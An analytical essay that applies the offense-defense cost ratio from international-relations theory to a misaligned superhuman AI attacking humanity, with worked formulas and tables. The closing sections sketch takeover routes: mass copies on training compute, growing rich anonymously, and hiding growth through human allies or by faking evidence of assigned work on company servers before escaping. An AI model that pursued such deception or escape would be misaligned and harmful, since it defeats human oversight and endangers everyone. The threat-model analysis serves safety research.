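# The Offense-Defense Cost Ratio and the Superhuman Attacker

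## The offense-defense balance and the superhuman attacker

The offense-defense balance is a concept from security studies, the part of political science that deals with war and the threat of war. It describes how easy attack is compared with defense, for a given pair of opponents and a given aim. Scholars often express it as a cost ratio, the least an attacker must spend to succeed divided by what the defender has spent, so a higher ratio means easier defense. They developed the concept for states with armies and borders, and researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. The hardest case there is an AI attacker with resources or skill far beyond what humans can muster.

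### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Robert Jervis, 1978) did much to establish the offense-defense balance in the study of international politics. Jervis starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. Each state has to protect itself, and much of what it does to become safer makes its neighbors less safe, which is the security dilemma. Private life has no close parallel, since a householder who puts bars on the windows does not threaten the neighbors.

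Before the First World War, for example, Britain and Germany each endangered the other by protecting itself, whatever either intended. Britain lived on imports and held colonies overseas, so it needed a fleet strong enough to keep the sea lanes open. A fleet that strong could also raid the German coast, cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British tended to forget that German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of their own ships.

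### When states can be secure without threatening each other

Jervis attributed most of the variation in how severe this dilemma is from one period to another to two variables. The first is whether a state can protect itself with weapons that are no use for attack, such as fixed fortifications. The second is the offense-defense balance. In Jervis's usage, offense has the advantage when it is easier for a state to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend its own.

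Jervis splits the offense-defense balance into a question about money and a question about timing. The money question is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The cost ratio comes from this question, and the answer governs arms races. Suppose fifty cents of new forces offsets a dollar of the rival's, and any forces a state buys could also be used to attack. If one state adds $100 million, its rival responds with $50 million, the first state adds another $25 million, and so on. The increases shrink toward zero and total $200 million. If it instead takes two dollars to offset one, the same first step leads to increases of $200 million, $400 million, then $800 million, and the race never levels off.

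The timing question is whether it is better to attack or wait with the forces a state already has. It matters most in a crisis. In 1914, European governments believed that whoever attacked first could push deep into the other's territory and disrupt its mobilization, so each had a reason to hurry. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that leaders who had known this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of invading.

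A 1922 agreement between the United States and Japan comes closer to what Jervis hoped states could achieve. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. The Japanese fleet was too small to beat the American fleet anywhere except near Japan. To attack Japan, the American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without protected bases while Japanese submarines and destroyers wore it down. Although Japan was weaker at sea, it was reasonably safe for some years.

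Later scholars turned this reasoning into a general theory. Its main prediction is that war is more likely when offense has the advantage and cooperation is more likely when defense does (Lynn-Jones, 2001, *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*). Researchers have applied the theory to ancient China and nineteenth-century Europe, and to alliances, arms races and nuclear strategy. Critics reply that nobody can measure the balance, or that it fails to predict which wars break out. Most of this dispute doesn't matter here, because the cost of attacking a particular defender could still be a meaningful quantity even if the theory of war among states were false. But Lynn-Jones also records a relevant criticism of the definition that Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed in 1998, which is that it confuses the balance with power and skill. That confusion might matter little between two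 European armies of similar size and training, but a superhuman attacker would have extreme power, extreme skill, or both.

### Rivals of comparable means

The theory was developed for opponents that were not hopelessly mismatched. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) defines offense as taking and holding territory, and one of the proposed measures of the balance is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. Jervis includes a similar condition in the most hopeful claim of the 1978 article, that a strong enough defensive advantage makes aggression almost impossible if the states are roughly equal in size.

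To show why surprise attacks tempt states more when conquest is easy, Van Evera imagines a first strike that turns a force ratio of 2 to 1 into 1 to 2. The reversal matters little if an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, but it is decisive if one and a half times is enough. The theory mostly deals with ratios of this size, roughly between one and three.

Jervis observes that when the defense dominates, small states can hold off large ones, and that fortifications served in some periods as a "great equalizer". Geography can have the same effect. The British statesman Arthur Balfour took comfort in Afghanistan's poor roads and lack of railways, because they kept Russia from bringing its far greater numbers to bear on the approaches to India. A favorable balance can therefore make up for some difference in power, which is a large part of why it is worth knowing. These cases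 don't show how large a difference it can make up for, since Russia did not outnumber the British on that frontier by a factor of a thousand, and its officers were not a thousand times better at planning a campaign.

### What kind of attacker

Most work applying the offense-defense balance to AI treats AI as a tool that people use. For instance, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) ask in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* what makes an AI system more useful to people who would harm society or to people who would protect it. They treat society as a whole as the affected party, rather than using the traditional pair of opponents. They also think attackers will often have the easier task, since exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defense.

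When the attacker is a superhuman AI, there are again two opponents, and the AI is one of them. Such an attacker must be misaligned, pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It is also a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI takeover as the risk that a sufficiently advanced AI might be both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The offense-defense balance affects only whether the AI is able to overpower humanity.

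Much of Jervis's original problem then no longer applies. Jervis was writing about states that would be content with what they have if they could be sure of keeping it. A misaligned AI might attack because it fears being shut down, in which case something like the security dilemma would apply, but it might equally attack because humans are an obstacle to its goals, and reassurance would not remove that motive. Territory also becomes irrelevant, or at least less central, because an AI that works by breaking into computers or persuading people has no frontier to cross. The theory's remaining question is how much a successful attack costs compared with the defense it has to beat.

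A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the advantage is relative to the holder's situation, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from every later attack. An AI that wrecked civilization and itself would have carried out a successful attack without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. The resources an attack requires therefore depend on whether it aims to rule or to destroy.

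It is better to assume an AI that is misaligned, superintelligent and far ahead of humanity in resources, skill or both, but that doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage from the outset. Assuming that advantage would settle the outcome by definition and make the cost ratio irrelevant. Whether the AI's lead is enough for domination depends in part on how many resources an attack requires.

Present systems fall short of this, though unevenly. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. The gap may shrink quickly, since OpenAI already uses AI to accelerate its own AI research, according to *OpenAI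 details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has responded to the dangers of faster progress by calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### Richer or more skilled

"Far ahead of humanity" can mean two things, which people often confuse even though an attacker can have either without the other. An AI might have far more resources than its opponents, such as computers, factories, money and machines. The power ratio, the attacker's total resources divided by the defender's, measures this lead. Or an AI might have far greater skill, and so get much more military or other effect from whatever resources it commits.

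Greater skill reduces the resources an attack requires, but greater wealth does not. Suppose humanity has 1,000 units of resources and has spent 100 of them on defense, and suppose an attacker of ordinary human skill would need 300 units to get through. An AI with ordinary skill and 300,000 units has a power ratio of 300. It still needs 300 units for the attack, but that is a thousandth of what it owns. Now take an AI with only 10 units, a hundredth of humanity's resources, and suppose (crudely) that it can do as much with each unit as an ordinary attacker can with 100. It needs 3 units to get through. Humanity loses in both cases, but the cost ratio is 3 for the rich AI and 0.03 for the skilled one.

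An AI could well be skilled but poor at the start of a conflict. It might have no money and run on someone else's hardware. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. They include strategy, social manipulation, technology research, and the ability to make itself more intelligent. The list also includes hacking, partly as a way to steal hardware and money, and economic productivity, as a way to earn money for the takeover. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that began with only skills like these might end up with resources too, so a cost ratio calculated at the start of the conflict could be badly out of date by the end.

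Skill is harder to observe than wealth. A few months into the Second World War, the French prime minister described the Western Front as a deadlock between forces of equal strength, in which an attacker could expect enormous casualties. Jervis reports that almost everyone except Hitler agreed. Germany had meanwhile put money and thought into finding a way around that kind of stalemate, and in 1940 France fell within weeks. Quincy Wright, a scholar of war whom Jervis quotes, took the German invasion as a sign that mechanized armies had given offense the advantage. Another possible explanation is that both sides had tanks and the Germans used them better. The fall of France is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't establish whether the balance had shifted for everybody or one army was simply more skilled.

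### Outweighed, inseparable or undefined

A cost ratio could fail against a superhuman attacker in more than one way, and the failures call for different responses. In the mildest case, the ratio still has a definite value, but the attacker's lead outweighs it. The rich AI above faces a ratio of 3, which favors the defense, but wins because it has 300 times the resources. The ratio is still correct in such a case, and a large enough increase in it would change the result, though some writers conclude that the balance matters less against a superhuman AI.

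A deeper problem is that it may be impossible to separate the offense-defense cost ratio from the attacker's skill. Even after a successful attack, such as Germany's against France in 1940, an observer might be unable to tell how much of the success came from cheap offense and how much from the attacker's exceptional skill. Estimating the ratio before an attack would be even harder, because people would have to identify the cheapest plan available to an opponent that may think of plans they cannot.

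The ratio might also be undefined. A cost ratio assumes that some finite amount of spending would bring success, and that the attacker's and defender's spending can be measured in the same units. If either assumption fails, there is no ratio for power to outweigh or skill to obscure. Which of these situations is the true one matters a good deal, especially for deciding whether to pay for stronger defenses now.

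## How the cost ratio is defined

### From offsetting a dollar to Y/X

The cost ratio comes from Jervis's question about how much spending on defense offsets a dollar of a rival's spending on attacking forces. The ratio is the attacker's spending divided by the defensive spending that offsets it, so if fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of attack, the ratio is 2.

Jervis also asked whether a state with a dollar to spare should buy offensive or defensive forces. This question compares two uses of one state's money rather than the spending of two opponents, so its answer can differ from that of the first question. A state might be able to offset its rival's attacking forces cheaply and still do better to spend its next dollar on offense, perhaps because it has already fortified every approach.

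In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin, an American scholar of international politics, defined a shift in the balance toward offense as a fall in the resources attackers need to overcome the defense. This definition gives the direction of a change but not the level of the cost ratio. A fall in the ratio from 1,000 to 500 is proportionally the same as a fall from 2 to 1, but a defender facing an attacker 100 times as rich would be safe after the first fall and in danger both before and after the second.

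In a 1995 article, Lynn-Jones expressed the level of the offense-defense balance as a ratio, using an example that Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) quote in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* A state has invested $1 million in its military and stays on the defensive. If another state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against it, the balance is 3:1.

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the same idea more carefully. If the defender has deployed forces that cost X, and an attacker would need forces that cost Y to take territory, the balance is Y/X. The same ratio works if we replace "take territory" with "break into the network" or "take over the world", and many writers on cyberwarfare have made roughly this substitution.

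X is the money the defender has actually spent, while Y is the least an attacker would have to spend to succeed, whether or not it has that much or ever attacks. In Lynn-Jones's example, an attacker that wastes money and wins with $5 million does not raise the ratio to 5, because $3 million would have been enough.

### Total and marginal ratios

Y/X compares the total cost of an attack with the defender's total spending. A defender deciding whether to spend more may care instead about how much one more unit of spending would raise the cost of an attack. The two ratios can differ greatly.

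Take an island that has spent 100 units on defense. An invader must first spend 250 on ships to cross the sea, and then half a unit on troops for each unit of defense waiting on the beach. The least it can spend is therefore

Y = 250 + 0.5 × X = 250 + 50 = 300.

The total ratio is 300/100, or 3. If the island buys one more unit of defense, the invader needs 300.5, so the marginal ratio is 0.5, a sixth of the total. The total ratio is higher because most of the island's protection comes from the water, which it didn't have to buy.

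Now suppose the island doubles its spending to 200. The invader needs 350, and the total ratio falls from 3 to 1.75. The island is no less safe, because an invader now has to spend 50 units more than before. The total ratio falls whenever the marginal ratio is below it, even if every purchase makes attack more expensive. Judging a defense program by whether it raised Y/X can therefore get the sign of its effect wrong.

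The marginal ratio can also be much higher than the total ratio. Suppose a defender has spent 100 but left one road unguarded, so an attack costs only 50 and the total ratio is 0.5. If spending 10 more would close the road and raise the cost of attack to 400, the total ratio would rise to about 3.6, and the marginal ratio for that purchase would be 350/10, or 35. The defender's position looks hopeless by the total ratio before the purchase, even though an excellent investment is available.

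Jervis's question about offsetting a dollar concerns the marginal ratio, which determines how an arms race unfolds. Suppose a rival of the island has built 300 units of invasion forces, just enough to invade. Each unit it adds then forces the island to spend two more to keep up, so the race escalates even though the total ratio was 3 at the start. A rival with only 100 units is 200 short, so the island can ignore much of its buildup before having to respond. The total ratio therefore helps determine whether a particular attacker can afford to attack, while the marginal ratio helps determine whether more defense is worth buying.

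### What has to be fixed before the ratio has a value

Calculating Y requires first specifying what counts as success, what losses are acceptable, the deadline, and who must succeed against whom.

The attacker's aim affects the cost ratio most. Suppose again that a country has spent 100 on its defense. Its neighbor might need to spend 60 to seize a border province and keep it, 300 to take the capital and dictate peace terms, and 1,200 to occupy the whole country against guerrilla resistance. These numbers are invented, but costs usually rise in this order. The cost ratio is then 0.6, 3 or 12, even though the armies and the year are the same. Offense has the advantage if the neighbor wants only the province, but it is at a large disadvantage if the neighbor wants to occupy the whole country.

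Statements about AI and the offense-defense balance often leave out the attacker's aim, even though the cost ratio depends on it. It may be cheap to steal data from a company, but we can't infer from this the ratio for disabling a country's power grid, let alone for controlling the world permanently.

The ratio depends on the losses an attacker will accept, because a small force can sometimes win if its commander is prepared to see most of it destroyed. Suppose the defender has spent 100. An attacker could win with 300 units if it accepted losing 200 of them, but would need 700 to keep its losses under 50. The ratio is 3 in the first case and 7 in the second. Y counts the forces an attacker has to buy, not the forces it loses, so the attacker's tolerance for losses has to be stated separately. An AI that regarded its machines as replaceable might face the lower ratio.

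Success also has to be judged at the end of the war. In 1914 Germany overran most of Belgium and part of northern France within weeks, but four years later it had lost. It had enough forces for the opening campaign, but all of them together were not enough to win the war. For an AI attacker, getting into one laboratory's servers would be like the opening campaign, and the cost of a takeover would also include whatever it needed to survive once people noticed and began switching machines off. Both sides keep spending in a long conflict, so X and Y have to cover the same period. Otherwise an analyst might compare an attacker's total spending over several years with what the defender had spent on the first day.

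Finally, definitions differ on whether the ratio applies to the whole international system or to a pair of opponents. Lynn-Jones describes an older approach, close to Jervis's, in which the balance has one value for the entire system at any given time. The argument for this is that the relative cost of attack and defense depends on technology, which is in principle open to every state, spreads fairly fast, and gets copied by the major powers. For Glaser and Kaufmann, a balance exists only between two particular opponents, and the ratio can differ depending on which one attacks. It depends on factors that vary from pair to pair, including geography, the strength of nationalism, and how far an attacker can use what it captures to pay for the rest of the conquest. For example, if an attack costs 300 in total and the attacker can get 80 of that from factories it seizes along the way, it needs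 only 220 of its own.

For a superhuman AI attacker, a cost ratio defined for a specific attacker and defender is much better than a single worldwide value. A worldwide value makes sense when all the players have access to roughly the same weapons. An AI that did years of research in secret would break that condition, because nobody else could copy its inventions. It might also be able to seize computers as it went, and an average over ordinary attackers would not reflect that.

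Lynn-Jones also lists what Glaser and Kaufmann leave out of the ratio: each side's total resources and skill, the behavior of possible allies, and the advantage of moving first. They exclude skill by assuming that both sides choose the best forces and strategies available to them. They need no extra assumption to exclude total resources, since Y is a price.

### Degrees and chances of success

Y/X treats success as all or nothing and as certain once the attacker has spent enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this often fits badly. A cyberattack on a country's infrastructure may do a little damage or a great deal, and nobody can be sure beforehand which it will be. Their more general version starts from a formula,

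E[S] = F(A, D).

Here A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S measures how well the attack goes. S could be the area of land captured, its economic value, or 1 for success and 0 for failure. E[S] is the expected value of S, the average result if the same attack could be repeated many times. If S can only be 1 or 0, E[S] is the probability that the attack succeeds. The function F is a contest success function, which economists use for competitions in which effort improves the odds without guaranteeing the result.

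When the attack is an attempt at world takeover, defining S as the share of the world that the attacker ends up controlling makes expected success ambiguous. An expected success of 0.5 could mean certain control of half the world or an even chance of controlling all of it, which are very different prospects for everyone else. Scoring takeover as 1 and anything less as 0 avoids the ambiguity.

Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures from F. Ratio-for-success starts from a chosen level of success, S*, and compares the defender's investment with the smallest attack that would reach that level:

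ratio-for-success = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*).

Success-from-a-ratio starts from the spending. It fixes the defender's investment at R* times the attacker's and gives the result the attacker can then expect:

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/R*, D).

Both formulas divide the defender's investment by the attacker's. Garfinkel and Dafoe chose this order so that an increase in the number would mean a shift toward offense. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio and the cost ratio defined above use the reverse order. A reader who mistakes a figure of 0.25 from Garfinkel and Dafoe's kind of analysis for a cost ratio will think that attack costs a quarter as much as defense, when it costs four times as much. Apart from this inversion, Glaser and Kaufmann's Y/X is the special case of ratio-for-success in which success is all or nothing and S* is 1.

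A worked example may help. Suppose the probability of success is

F(A, D) = A² / (A² + (2D)²),

a simple function of a type common in economics, and suppose the defender has spent 100. An attacker that spends 200 has an even chance. Better odds cost more:

| Chance of success required | Least attack spending | Cost ratio (attacker over defender) | Ratio-for-success (defender over attacker) |
|---|---|---|---|
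| 50% | 200 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 306 | 3.1 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 600 | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 1,990 | 19.9 | 0.05 |

The cost ratio rises tenfold from the top row to the bottom row because the attacker insists on better odds of success. The weapons, terrain and defenses are the same in both. A cautious AI that expected to be deleted if its attack failed might want odds like those in the bottom row. An AI that expected to be deleted anyway might accept the odds in the top row, or much worse ones.

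The same function can also be used to find the attacker's probability of success from the ratio of its spending to the defender's. An attacker that spends as much as the defender succeeds 20 percent of the time, one that spends three times as much succeeds 69 percent of the time, and one that spends ten times as much succeeds 96 percent of the time. Van Evera's measure for opponents with comparable resources also starts from a spending ratio, which it sets near 1. When the attacker's spending is known but its chance of success is not, this use of the function is more convenient than finding the ratio from a probability of success.

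### A constant or a function

Under Lynn-Jones's 1995 definition, if $3 million is just enough to beat a defender that has invested $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat one that has invested $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe observe that an unqualified balance of 3:1 means that investing three times as much as the defender is always necessary and sufficient for the attacker to win.

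Glaser and Kaufmann tie Y to the forces the defender has actually deployed, so the offense-defense balance can vary with how much the defender invests. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the two did not highlight this consequence. The island, for example, faces a ratio of 3 when it has spent 100 and 1.75 when it has spent 200, with the same sea, ships and guns.

When the ratio is constant, the total and marginal ratios are the same. If Y is always 3 × X, each extra unit of defense adds three units to the cost of attack. People often assume a constant ratio without saying so when they reason casually about defense. For example, someone who learns that attackers currently need to spend three times what defenders spend might infer that another billion dollars of defense would cost attackers another three billion. That inference is correct if the ratio is constant, but in the island example it overstates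 the added cost to attackers by a factor of six.

Lynn-Jones seems to have loosened the assumption later. In the 2001 paper on the theory's future, Lynn-Jones proposes measuring the balance through military exercises and allows that the result might differ between a brigade and a division. Analysts could then average the balances or report several, much as economists publish several measures of the money supply.

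### Attacking compared with defending

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, defines the balance by what a state can expect to gain or lose, rather than by costs. His measure is the expected value to a state of attacking its rival minus the expected value to the same state of defending itself when the rival attacks. Any feature of technology or geography that increases this difference shifts the balance toward offense. A wider sea between two countries, for example, reduces the difference because each has less to gain by attacking and less to fear from being attacked.

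Fearon wanted to distinguish the offense-defense balance from the probability that an attacker will win. Suppose attacking is worth 20 to a state and defending is worth minus 10, a difference of 30. The state then grows much richer, so that attacking is worth 60 and defending 30. The balance of power has shifted and the state is far more likely to win a war, but the difference, which measures the offense-defense balance, is still 30. In Fearon's view, writers who find an "offensive advantage" wherever an attacker is likely to do well confuse the two balances. Success-from-a-ratio is also a probability, but it avoids this confusion because it holds the ratio of the two sides' spending fixed.

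Fearon thinks the two approaches are related. The smaller the force advantage an attacker needs, the more attractive attacking is compared with defending, at least if attackers get some head start in mobilizing. Fearon does not work out the full relation.

The two approaches could give completely different results for a superhuman attacker. An AI strong enough to win whether it struck first or waited to be struck would end up in much the same position either way, so the difference between its two expected values would be small, and better human defenses might hardly change it. Its attack could still cost 3 times what humanity had spent on defense, or 300 times. Costs are therefore the better starting point for asking what defenses do against such an opponent, while Fearon's measure is better for asking whether two states of similar strength have reason to attack each other.

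### Whether anyone can measure it

The political scientist Jack Levy reviewed the literature in 1984 and concluded that the concept of an offense-defense balance was too vague to be useful in theoretical work. Writers had used the term for the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of particular weapons, the resources an attacker needs, and the incentive to strike first, so a claim about one of these may not hold for the others.

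The complaint still applied after 1984. Lynn-Jones counted four competing definitions in 2001. Van Evera's is the broadest and includes military technology, doctrine, troop placement, geography, the popularity of governments, and alliances. Richard Betts criticized it as a "gross megavariable". Fearon objects in particular to the inclusion of diplomacy. If states are counted as having a balance that favors defense because they conduct defensive diplomacy, then to say that such a balance goes with peace is close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it.

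Y/X is much harder to criticize as vague, because it has a definite value once someone specifies the opponents, the aim, the acceptable losses and the required odds. People can still object that, in practice, nobody can find out what that value is.

Lynn-Jones imagines an annual contest at Fort Irwin, California, the U.S. Army's main training center, to show that the balance could conceivably be measured. The defending commander gets a fixed budget, buys any mix of existing conventional weapons and troops at current prices, and chooses the tactics for holding a position. The attacking commander also buys forces and chooses tactics, but with a budget that grows each round. The exercise continues until the attacker wins every time, or 70 or 90 percent of the time, and the attacker's budget at that point gives the balance. Lynn-Jones notes that this is strictly speaking a defense-offense balance,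 since a higher number means a stronger defense. The rules exclude nuclear weapons, which might give the defender an absolute advantage.

Lynn-Jones holds that the choice of threshold does not matter as long as it stays the same from year to year, because the purpose is to detect trends. He compares it to the consumer price index, which is a usable guide to inflation even though it tracks a basket of goods that most people do not regularly buy. But the threshold matters a great deal for judging whether a given attacker could win. With the function in the table above, raising the threshold from 70 to 90 percent would almost double the ratio.

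Glaser and Kaufmann give a more practical answer. They argue that critics have exaggerated the difficulty and that analysts can measure the balance about as well as they can compare military forces. Defense ministries routinely make such comparisons, called net assessments, to estimate how a war between two given forces would go. To get a cost ratio from this, an analyst holds the defender's forces fixed, asks whether an attacking force of a certain size would win, and enlarges it on paper until it would. The price of that force is Y. Lynn-Jones remarks that this is not fundamentally different from how John Mearsheimer, a leading critic of the theory, estimates whether one state could overrun another in a rapid armored attack.

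This seems a good reply to anyone who trusts net assessment but distrusts the offense-defense balance, though it is weaker against someone who doubts both. Before the fall of France, some people expected a deadlock, and a cost ratio calculated from their estimates would have been as wrong as the estimates.

Fearon prefers to judge the offense-defense balance by the wars themselves. When opponents are roughly equal, long wars of attrition with few decisive battles indicate that defense is strong, and short, decisive wars indicate that offense is strong. By this test, defense was stronger in Europe between 1648 and 1789 than between 1815 and 1914. The method doesn't require sorting weapons into offensive and defensive ones, but it does require a record of wars between opponents of similar strength.

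Neither condition holds for a superhuman AI. There have been no wars involving one to examine, and an exercise at Fort Irwin with the best available AI commanding the attack would measure the ratio for that AI, not for a much better one. Net assessment doesn't solve this problem, because the analyst would have to predict the plans of an AI that plans better than the analyst does.

Lynn-Jones advises scholars to choose the definition that suits their question instead of looking for a single correct one. For the question of whether an AI could overpower humanity, Y/X can be useful even to someone who cannot measure it. If humanity has spent 100 units on the relevant defenses and an AI can obtain at most 50, the AI has enough resources for the attack only if the ratio is 0.5 or lower. If the AI has 50,000, the ratio would have to be above 500 to stop it.

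## Whether vastly greater resources make the ratio irrelevant

A cost ratio above 500 would be far higher than any in the military examples, and stopping a still richer AI would take a higher one. It is tempting to conclude that the ratio stops mattering once an attacker is rich enough. The argument goes like this:

1. A superhuman AI would have vastly more resources than humanity.
2. An attacker with vastly more resources than the defender can pay whatever an attack costs, so it wins at any cost ratio.
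3. The cost ratio therefore does not matter when the attacker is a superhuman AI.

*Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, an article on the AI risk Q&A website AISafety.info, makes a milder claim. It discusses conflicts between humans who use AI, where engineered pathogens might help attackers and faster vaccine development might help defenders. A footnote calls this framework "less relevant" to a conflict between humanity and a misaligned superhuman AI, because such an AI would probably have a large technological advantage.

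The claim that better technology makes the ratio "less relevant" does not establish that greater wealth makes it irrelevant. Better technology could make an AI richer, by letting it build factories and computers faster than people can, or it could make each attack cheaper. Cheaper attacks lower the cost ratio, which is a reason to recalculate it rather than ignore it. The argument for irrelevance requires that the attacker can afford to win even if the ratio does not change.

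### Dividing the power ratio by the cost ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann's theory already has a place for wealth, outside the cost ratio. If we leave skill aside as a separate variable, an attacker's prospects are

prospects = power ratio / cost ratio.

Suppose for now that both sides commit the same share of their resources to the conflict. The attacker then has enough resources for a successful attack only if the result is 1 or more. The result is a multiple of the resources needed, not a probability, so a result of 5 means that the attacker has five times what it needs to reach the odds of success assumed in the cost ratio.

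The cost ratio can decide the outcome even when an AI has vastly more resources than humanity. An AI with 20 times humanity's resources that faces a cost ratio of 3 has prospects of 20/3, or about 6.7. If humanity improves its defenses until the ratio is 30, the AI's prospects fall to 0.67, and it no longer has enough resources to win. The same improvement would not stop an AI with 100 times humanity's resources, because its prospects would fall from about 33 to 3.3, which is still enough to win.

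| Power ratio | Prospects at a cost ratio of 3 | Prospects at a cost ratio of 30 | Prospects at a cost ratio of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 33 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 33 | 3.3 |

For any particular cost ratio, an attacker with enough resources could overcome it. The argument for irrelevance requires a single attacker who could overcome every ratio, which doesn't follow, and no attacker with finite resources could do that. How high the ratio can go depends on what defenses are possible, and some defenses may be unbeatable with any amount of resources.

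Even when a higher cost ratio doesn't change who wins, it increases the share of its resources that the attacker must use to win. If humanity commits everything it has, the AI with a power ratio of 100 must use 3 percent of its resources when the cost ratio is 3 and 30 percent when it is 30. An AI that wanted those resources for something else might be willing to use 3 percent but not 30.

Real opponents rarely commit equal shares of what they have. If the attacker commits a share *a* of its resources and the defender has committed a share *d*, the formula becomes

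prospects = (power ratio × *a*/*d*) / cost ratio.

The AI with a power ratio of 20 fails against a cost ratio of 30 if both sides commit everything, because it has only 0.67 times the resources it needs to win. If humanity has put only a tenth of its resources into defense and the AI commits all of its own, that figure rises to 6.7. If the AI can spare only 2 percent of its resources against the same defense, the figure falls to 0.13. The cost ratio here is the one that applies at the level of resources the defender actually commits. We therefore learn little from comparing total resources until we know how much each side is using.

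### Where a vast lead would come from

There is reason to expect AIs to match or exceed humanity's resources even if they aren't superintelligent. Suppose a company develops an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the computers that trained it could then run a great many copies.

To get a sense of scale, we can use figures within the range of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power it would take to develop AI that could transform the world. If training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations per second, the computing power used for training could run a single copy for

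10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each machine, so their number might grow into the billions. If they then coordinated against humanity, people would face an opponent with human abilities and a population comparable to their own.

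The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. If training took 10^27 operations and running a copy took as much computation as before, there would be about 300,000 copies, a smaller workforce than Amazon's. A company that rented its computers would also have to pay for them again to run copies after training. If training had used 99 percent of its budget, the remaining 1 percent would pay for about 3 million copies for a year instead of 300 million. Investors would probably supply more money once the system had proved its worth, so this limit looks temporary.

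If the AIs' economy grew to the size of the human one, the power ratio would be about 1. That would be extremely dangerous, but the cost ratio would still matter, since a cost ratio of 3 would be enough to stop an attack and 0.5 would not. The argument from numbers is a good reason to think that AIs of ordinary ability could threaten humanity. But it doesn't make the cost ratio irrelevant unless the AIs' economy grows many times larger than the human one, which might happen if AIs doing research kept making more and better AIs.

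Seizing human property is not a quick way to get a vast lead either. If total resources are fixed, an AI that holds half of them has a power ratio of 1, and an AI that holds three quarters has a ratio of 3. It would need about 95 percent to reach a ratio of 20 and about 99 percent to reach 100, and by then most of the conflict would be over. An AI that is 100 times as rich as humanity before it attacks must therefore have created most of that wealth itself.

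Building up vast resources takes time, and an AI may start with nothing. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* suggests that an AI's behavior would depend on its strength. A weak AI might obey, one about as powerful as humanity might trade, and only a sufficiently capable one might attempt a takeover. A weak AI could still grow rich anonymously. AISafety.info's example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without doing anything that required being human. This is a good reason to think an AI could get rich without a body or a legal identity. But even $100 billion would be about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

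An AI that is still acquiring resources is vulnerable. People own the buildings its servers are in and can cut the power. If the AI attacks too early, it loses, but if it waits, someone may notice what it is doing.

One reply is that the AI could make its growth look ordinary. Human allies could rent servers and buy property for it, and the operation might look like an investment firm. It could also use a company's own servers while faking evidence that it was doing its assigned work. Once it had a secure site and some weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. Restricting AI to a small part of the world's computers wouldn't remove the danger, because a single AI that escaped could spread to the rest.

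Warning signs might not help much, because people in civil wars and revolutions often go from grumbling to fighting faster than governments can react. But nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover, whereas a civil war usually has people on both sides who expect to gain from it. That should make it easier to unite against a takeover, although humanity's record on global problems is not very encouraging.

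The AIs would have to cooperate too. Systems with similar training might share many goals, but even small differences could turn powerful AIs against each other. AIs that fought on the human side would count toward humanity's resources, so a world full of AIs would not necessarily give the attacker a high power ratio.

The cost ratio matters while the AI's resources are still growing. Suppose an AI starts with a thousandth of humanity's resources and doubles them every month, while humanity's stay the same and both sides are ready to commit everything. At a cost ratio of 3, the AI has enough resources for a successful attack after about 11.6 months. At a cost ratio of 30, it needs about 14.9 months. The tenfold increase delays the attack by 3.3 months, or by 3.3 years if each doubling takes a year. Even people who are certain that the AI will eventually have 10,000 times humanity's resources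 should care about the ratio if they think someone might use the extra time to discover the AI and shut it down. If nobody would do so, a higher ratio only postpones humanity's defeat.

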